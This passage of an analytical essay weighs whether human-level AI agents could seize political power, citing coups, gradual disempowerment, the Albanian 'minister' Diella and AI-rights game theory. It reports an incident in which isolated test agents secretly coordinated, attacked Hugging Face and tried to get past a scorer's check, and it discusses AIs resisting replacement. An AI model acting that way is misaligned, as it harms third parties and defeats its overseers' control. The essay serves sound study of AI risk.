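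People can become attached to a model, though. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users, some of whom described it as a friend, protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI permanently withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite continued protests. The protesters wanted to keep a companion, and there is no sign that they would have followed its political instructions.

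### Being handed decisions

An agent that can influence the few people who already make political decisions doesn't have to win over millions. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he quite often used AI tools such as ChatGPT for a second opinion. Asking for a second opinion transfers no authority, but an adviser can become powerful by choosing which options its client sees. It becomes more powerful if it also writes the documents and checks whether people have acted on them.

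Stalin gained power through administration. In 1922 he became general secretary of the Communist Party, a post that his more famous colleagues regarded as mostly clerical. It let him influence appointments and control much of the information that reached the leadership, and within seven years he had defeated all of them. An agent that screened job applicants and summarised reports for a ministry would have some of the same powers. But Stalin also had a seat and a vote on the party's ruling committee, and the officials he promoted knew that they owed their positions to him.

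Albania has gone furthest in presenting an AI as a government official. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a chatbot that already helped people use the government's website, as the minister responsible for public procurement. He promised that it would make government contracts free of corruption. Diella had no independent legal power, because a presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. A state agency had built Diella with Microsoft's help, using an OpenAI model.

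In such a system, decisions rest with the people who write the criteria for a contract, choose what information the software receives and can change its instructions. Putting an AI between them and the result may make their influence harder to see. In December 2025 a court placed the head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected bid-rigging there. The allegations concerned officials' conduct, not Diella's decisions.

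Rama's other plan received less attention but could give AI more influence. He announced in October 2025 that each of his party's 83 members of parliament would get an AI assistant to record debates, summarise what the member had missed and suggest how to respond. The members would still cast the votes, but if they all relied on the same model to summarise debates, whoever configured it could affect all 83 votes.

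*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this pattern to all of society. In its scenario, politicians formally make decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. No AI has to plot or even want power for this to happen. Ministries and companies adopt AI because it is cheaper and faster, and those that refuse fall behind their competitors.

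Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight in wars, all of which people can refuse to do. If AI systems did most of the work and taxes on their profits supplied most government revenue, a government would lose much of its practical reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to the public. Economic and political changes could then reinforce each other, as companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to lobby for rules that let them replace more.

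Norway is a partial counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it began earning large sums from oil in the 1970s, and it has stayed one. Established institutions can evidently survive when a government comes to depend less on its people's taxes. But Norway still needs Norwegian officials, soldiers and workers, so its experience doesn't show what would happen if a state could replace them too.

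Another objection, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' paper and similar work, is that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. A financial crash, a war or a public backlash could stop the process before people lost the ability to reverse it. But Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't require superhuman AI. Agents as good as capable officials, and much cheaper, might be enough to displace most of the people whose cooperation governments now need.

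In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, it may be hard to tell whether people or AI systems are making the decisions. If a minister receives 200 recommendations from an AI system in a ten-hour day, which leaves three minutes for each, and approves 198, the advice may be excellent or the minister may have stopped judging it. The ministry could find out by adding a few deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many the minister rejects. A minister who rejects nearly all of them is still making the decisions, but one who rejects none has handed that job to the AI system, even if the minister still signs every document.

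When people hand decisions to an agent, it gains power to pursue its own aims only if it departs from its principal's policy and nobody notices or can correct it. An agent that applies the policy faithfully has no more independent power than a calculator. In Bales's terms, humans could lose power in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario without any particular AI gaining it.

The same thing could happen inside companies. *A model of the final phase*, an internet forum post, proposes that AI companies' own models will gradually take over management, and suggests picturing the model in place of the chief executive. One commenter pointed out that chief executives have to deal with particular subordinates and customers, and wondered how much of the job consists of learning about those people. A board that can replace a chief executive could presumably also switch to another model, unless it had come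 to depend on the first one for advice about whether to switch.

### Force

As the record of coups shows, even generals need other soldiers to join in or stand aside. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could change this. Their reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. Anyone who wants to seize and hold a country needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, police and officials.
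2. Those people can refuse, which stops many attempts and discourages others.
3. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do these people's jobs.
4. A small group, or even one person, could then take power without asking them.

They identify three conditions that would make such a coup easier. A head of state might have military AI systems that obey him personally rather than the law. Someone at an AI company might secretly train its models to serve that person, and those models might later spread through the government. Or a small group might have sole access to much better AI than anyone else has, including anyone who would try to stop the coup.

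Large undertakings have needed many people. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs about 1.5 million. Hadshar also acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Automation would matter most there, because it could remove the need for many people, an obstacle that has so far been very effective.

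Step 3 is only partly true of human-level agents, which can't guard a building or arrest a president. They could replace a plotter's planners, analysts and clerks, but replacing the soldiers would take many armed robots or drones under the plotter's control. Hadshar points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, when their leaders persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene. Agents might therefore help human plotters long before robots could replace an army. But commanders on the other side could also use agents, for example to check claims about who was winning.

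Even a successful coup of this kind would first give power to the person the AI systems were working for. It would count as an AI takeover only if the systems then stopped obeying that person. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thinks this is a serious danger. Someone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI with that power, and can't easily use people to keep it in check, because the coup was meant to do without them. But the commenter also says that if the AI takes over a country and hands it to the person who asked, that is some evidence that it does what people tell it to.

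The Mamluks of Egypt show that armed servants can replace their masters. They were soldiers whom the sultans had bought as slaves, partly because slaves with no local family seemed more loyal than free men. In 1250 a group of them killed the new sultan, who was promoting his own followers, and Mamluks ruled the country until 1517. The group had weapons, lived and trained together, and expected to suffer under the new sultan. A dictator's AI systems might also have weapons, but it is much less clear whether they would have a common purpose or any reason to turn on the dictator.

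### A skilled adviser to someone already powerful

The most ambitious claim about human-level agents in politics comes from a discussion of AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario by Alex Kastner published in October 2025. In the scenario, the head of an AI company gains supreme power with the help of Agent-5, an AI with superhuman political skill. Agent-5 influences people all over the internet with messages suited to each person's emotions, and the CEO takes credit for the benefits it brings. In an earlier draft, the CEO took power in a military coup, but Kastner decided that an AI able to manage a coup could probably succeed by gentler means.

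In a later comment, Kastner wrote that the AI might not have to be superhuman at politics. He tentatively thinks similar events would have a big chance of happening if the AI matched the best human politicians, had a lot of information about what everyone involved wanted and knew, and could coordinate its influence on all of them. He adds that the chief executive has to start with power and prestige, and could conceivably have risen without the AI if he had been lucky and politically astute.

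Political skill would be the least unusual of these advantages, because anyone who reaches the top of national politics already competes against very able politicians. The agent's edge would have to come from information and from working on many people at once. Copies of the agent could supply some of this fairly cheaply. At $18 an hour, running one agent nonstop for each of the 535 members of the US Congress would cost about $84 million a year. Each agent could read everything its member had said in public, follow every vote and suggest what might win them over.

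Members' private conversations with one another are more valuable and harder to get. An AI company might have some of this information, since officials and their staff use chatbots, but reading customers' conversations for political advantage would cause a scandal if any employee revealed it. Being well informed also has limits. When Lyndon Johnson led the Senate in the 1950s, he was famous for knowing what every senator wanted, and he used that knowledge to pass laws that others had thought impossible. But it didn't win him the 1960 Democratic nomination, which depended on party delegates across the country and went to John F. Kennedy.

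A commenter on the forum version of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubts that subtle manipulation by an AI could make the chief executive much more than ten times as likely to become dictator. The commenter first made this claim about Agent-5, but limited it to weaker AIs, which would include human-level agents, after learning how capable Agent-5 was meant to be. If the chief executive's chance were otherwise one in 10,000, a tenfold increase would raise it to one in 1,000. Neither the tenfold limit nor the starting chance is based on data, but the example shows that an AI could greatly improve the chief executive's chances and still leave them low.

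Other people would also respond. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a forum discussion, recounts the objection that power is mostly an efficient market, meaning that somebody ambitious would probably have used any easy way to gain power already, and that people adapt once they notice a new method. This objection is persuasive if rival politicians can rent agents as good as the chief executive's, but weaker if one company keeps its best model to itself for a year or two. Its opponents might then not realise what they were facing until the chief executive had gained control of the bodies that could restrain him.

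Kastner's claim is therefore plausible for someone who is already close to the top and has much better agents than anyone else. We can infer little from it about an agent that has no such patron, or whose patron loses interest. Thomas Cromwell, a blacksmith's son, became Henry VIII's chief minister and ran much of the English government for several years. In 1540 the king turned against him and had him executed, just over three months after making him an earl.

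## Whether many agents would act together, and who would oppose them

An adviser like Cromwell depends on a patron, but a hundred million agents with a common purpose might not need one. In his population argument, Karnofsky simply assumes that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He argues on Cold Takes that a balance of power among the many companies and governments with AI doesn't help if the AIs have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them. The outcome then depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans.

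The total matters little without that willingness. A hundred million agents working for a million principals would be a workforce with many employers. The United States has about 160 million workers, who could bring the country to a halt by all staying home on the same day. They never have, because they work for different people and want different things.

Even groups with a shared grievance often split. In 1857 Indian soldiers in the East India Company's armies outnumbered British ones by at least five to one. Most of the Bengal army rebelled that year, but most soldiers in the Madras and Bombay armies did not, and thousands of newly recruited Punjabis fought for the British. With reinforcements from home, the British had crushed most of the revolt by the end of 1858, the opposite of what someone would have predicted by counting only Indian and British soldiers.

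### Why agents might cooperate, and why they might not

Copies of one model have an unusual reason to trust each other. According to *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI*, an unsigned question-and-answer page, each copy knows that the others will think as it does, so copies might be able to make joint plans without communicating. Such planning works best if the copies are in the same situation. If one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for a seller, they may predict each other very well and still want different prices.

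Training might also give different models similar aims, because developers use similar methods and much of the same text. Their models may turn out more like one another than like people. But similar aims can make agents rivals. Two agents that each try to maximise their own principal's profit will cooperate when both gain, as the simulated vending-machine agents did when they fixed prices, and compete when only one can. Many agents, such as those a bank uses to report suspicious payments, will also have instructions that conflict with any conspiracy.

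Communication is the easiest part of acting together. Karnofsky says in a footnote that AIs seem to have many ways to coordinate, such as emailing each other. But an agent that receives an email proposing a revolt can't easily tell whether it comes from a fellow conspirator, a competitor or an investigator posing as an AI. Some critics of Karnofsky's scenario argue that anything that helped agents verify one another's intentions, such as a way to inspect a model's internal workings, would also help their owners verify those intentions. However, a copy of an agent might predict another copy better than any human inspector could.

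Similarity between agents can make a united effort more likely, although it makes a million attempts at something unlikely to succeed less useful. In an invented example, the agents belong to twenty groups, a takeover needs at least fifteen groups, and each group has a 60% chance of joining. If the groups decide independently, the chance that at least fifteen join is about 13%. If all twenty run the same model and always decide alike, the chance is 60%.

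Similarity between agents also lowers the risk that any of them betrays the others. If each of a thousand conspirators independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling the authorities, the chance that none of them does is 37%. If they were identical copies in identical situations, they would all make the same choice, and the chance would be 99.9%. For real agents it would be somewhere in between, because they have different instructions and have seen different things.

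Agents that try to cooperate may still do it badly. Yubin Kim and colleagues tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). On financial analysis, which agents can divide up, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every type of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A long political campaign involves both kinds of work, so adding agents might speed up its research without improving its strategy.

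*Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a reply to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that his scenario needs something like a central strategy engine, which would maintain an accurate picture of the world and keep turning it into plans for the whole population of agents. It raises the questions of what it would take to build a picture as good as the US military's and what warning signs would appear along the way. A human-level agent could presumably do the work of one staff officer, but organising millions of agents would require job descriptions, a chain of command and some way to settle disputes, all of which human organisations take years to develop. However, AI companies might develop much of this for their own use, and rebelling agents could then use it.

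### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 is the best evidence that agents will sometimes cooperate without being told to. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway. About 700 of these then joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both of which study AI risk.

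The agents were trying to get the automated scorer to pass them, not to gain money or power. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. METR concluded that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

Of 533 agents already in contact with one another when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some ran experiments that risked making them fail their own tasks so that others could learn from the results. This is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score, although some believed they had already spoiled their chances.

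A rough hierarchy also formed. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

The agents still failed to achieve their aim during the week that the investigation covered. They duplicated work and sometimes fell into conflict. Within hours they had found a shortcut that would have worked, but they shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers and reject them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't have. A group with more varied members might have included one that tried the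 shortcut and told the rest.

The conditions were unusually favourable for cooperation. All the agents belonged to one company, worked on similar tasks and faced the same scorer, and most were the same model. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title, attributes most of the activity to one internal OpenAI model and only about 5% to another, GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident shows that similar agents with a common problem may work together against their instructions. It provides little evidence about agents from rival companies or agents whose principals want opposite things.

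At least one agent judged the effort malicious and decided not to take part, according to the version of the report on LessWrong, an internet forum. One reader there criticised OpenAI for setting the investigators restrictive terms. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, but the two sides agreed on the seven questions, only one of which OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had six days on the premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the general finding that hundreds of agents worked together.

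### Who would be on the other side

People opposing a group of hostile agents would have agents too. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace argues that AI systems should be compared with humans who have the latest AI tools. An AI art system in 2022 was much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a 2022 artist who used AI. If hostile agents wrote clever lawsuits, their opponents could rent equally clever AI lawyers.

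A commenter replied that if AI is better than humans, a team of two AIs will beat a team of one human and one AI, and will also communicate faster. This is a good reply if AI is better at everything, but human-level agents are only faster, so a human partner would slow the team down without necessarily making its decisions worse. The delay would matter a lot in defending a computer network, where a few minutes can affect the outcome, but hardly at all in a court case that lasts two years.

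Companies have selfish reasons to oppose a conspiracy among their agents. An agent that secretly works for someone else wastes computing power that its owner pays for, and a rival firm would be eager to expose it. Grace also expects distrust to reduce how much agents can gain. An employer who can't tell what an agent values has a reason to hire a person instead, even if the agent does the job equally well. Competition may weaken both effects, since a company that checks its agents carefully will spend more and move more slowly than one that doesn't.

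Competition between states also complicates Karnofsky's scenario for 2036. By then the United States and China would probably have spent years competing over chips and AI, and one might trail the other by only months. Each government would try to keep its agents away from the other's, which would make a worldwide revolt harder to organise. But a government that feared falling behind might test its models less carefully and put them in charge of weapons sooner, which could make a revolt within one country more dangerous.

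In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a personal essay on OpenAI's website, Ball (2026) argues that a free society needs a balance in which no small group of people or organisations can dominate the rest. He compares this to James Madison's plan for the American constitution, which set ambition against ambition. He also wants an AI's high-stakes actions to be traceable to a responsible person or an organisation that people control, so that courts can hold someone to account. But he warns that spreading AI widely won't solve every problem, and cites the Hugging Face incident as an example of agents building on one another's discoveries in ways nobody had authorised.

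Ball is right that widespread ownership is not enough. Suppose 10 million of 100 million running agents turn against people. If the other 90 million stay loyal, they outnumber the hostile agents nine to one, even without counting humans. But if all the models have the same hidden flaw, the other 90 million may be disloyal too, however many companies own them. Karnofsky's answer to the balance-of-power objection therefore works only if disloyalty spreads across rival developers' models, and nobody has shown that it would.

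### Power that comes from society

Grace's most fundamental objection is that humans did not become powerful through individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from what generations of people discovered and shared, and from institutions that let strangers work together. Without access to that knowledge and those institutions, a mind as intelligent as one human might manage little more than Alice.

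Grace acknowledges that an agent trained on human writing has access to much of this knowledge, and she guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. But she thinks what people can do with society's knowledge depends on whether others employ, listen to, pay or elect them. Humans may refuse to give agents these opportunities. If agents sell their work and the income goes to their owners, the agents add to society's wealth without building up any of their own.

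Grace also doubts that somewhat greater intelligence wins power. By her figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than other people. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the century's most gifted mathematicians, working on it. By this reasoning, a single agent slightly better than any human couldn't match what a whole society achieves.

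This objection is strong against the argument from exceptional individuals but weaker against the population argument, because a hundred million agents could form something like a society, dividing up research and passing on what they learned. Grace accepts this and says the outcome probably depends on how much thinking the AIs do in total and how much of it serves their own goals. If advanced AI at first does only a small part of the world's thinking, she expects people to gain decades of experience dealing with its attempts to take power.

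Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of halting the development of superintelligence, don't think there would be such a long delay. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI need not first become a civilisation to be dangerous. A human takes decades to raise, whereas a company can copy a trained AI as soon as it has the computers. They estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running in August 2025. They also expect an AI to use the factories, laboratories and computers that people have already built.

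Their reply addresses the number of copies better than it addresses cooperation. They acknowledge that today's fleets of AIs "aren't all working in harmony". Their point about infrastructure also assumes a superintelligence, whereas human-level agents would need technicians to repair power lines and replace broken chips. People could therefore do great damage to a hostile population of agents by not turning up for work. Robots could eventually remove this dependence, but somebody would have to build a very large number of them first.

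Grace also suggests that the usual argument for AI risk proves too much, because it would apply to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end civilisation. Anyone who replies that corporations are safer because they consist of people must explain how much of their safety comes from that. This matters for companies run by agents, which would have a corporation's powers without employees who can refuse an order, leak a document or resign.

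In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply to Grace point by point and defend the case for taking the risk seriously, though they agree that several questions need more research. Grace herself thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Whether trade would pay better than conflict

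Even agents that could act together might prefer not to fight. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could make peace the better choice by letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue. They begin with what they think will happen if AIs remain property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would like to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI would like to prevent this, because it can't pursue its goals after being replaced. Each side then has a reason to strike first, as in this table of invented payoffs:

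| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs each get more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

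Giving AIs a right not to be shut down arbitrarily wouldn't reliably solve this problem. Such a right transfers something from humans to AIs, so humans would be tempted to cancel the right later, and the AIs would know this. In some versions of the game, no such transfer can work. If a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 to make submission better for the AIs than fighting. That would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone.

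Trade is different because both sides gain. Suppose a seller values some goods at 1, and a buyer who values them at 6 pays 3 for them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side's payoff rises from 1 to 3. Without enforceable contracts, the buyer would do better to take the goods without paying, and the seller to take the money without delivering, so neither would make the deal. A court that penalizes cheating removes the incentive to cheat.

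No court could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because the victims of a breach might not survive to sue. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on billions of small exchanges, such as computing power in return for a cancer treatment. Over time, these would be worth far more than what either side could seize in a war. They note that countries that trade heavily with each other are less likely to fight, although Britain and Germany were among each other's largest trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

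War also destroys some of what the sides are fighting over. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect to get 40%. Both would do better with a peaceful division that gave each side more than 40%. But a peaceful division may not be fair. If the AIs had a 95% chance of winning the same war, they could expect to get 76% of all resources, so humans would have to give them at least that much to avoid war. If the AIs had a 99.9% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, humans could keep about 1% at most.

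Salib and Goldstein recognise that their argument fails if AIs become so powerful that they could attack while losing and risking almost nothing. It also fails if humans have nothing useful left to sell. That could take longer than it seems, because even an AI better at every job might hire people for the less valuable ones, to save its limited computing power for the rest. For computer work, though, people could charge no more per hour than an agent costs. The case for peace is stronger with human-level agents, because they can't do physical work and would risk a great deal by attacking.

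Peace also requires trust. Once trade is possible, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would rather cooperate if it expects the other to do so. But mutual attack remains a stable outcome, since a side that expects an attack would rather strike too. Misjudging the other side's strength or intentions could therefore start a war that neither wanted. An AI that expected to become much stronger might also trade peacefully for ten years and then attack, in which case trade would only have delayed the attack.

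The model treats humans as one player and AIs as another, so it assumes coordination, as Karnofsky does. If the agents are divided, one that attacks alone will almost certainly lose, so it has even more reason to trade. Salib and Goldstein warn that if copies can coordinate very easily, property and contract rights may no longer give them enough reason to keep the peace. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to copy themselves. But the companies that own the models already make as many copies as they can profitably run, so this would limit the number of agents only if it also restrained those companies.
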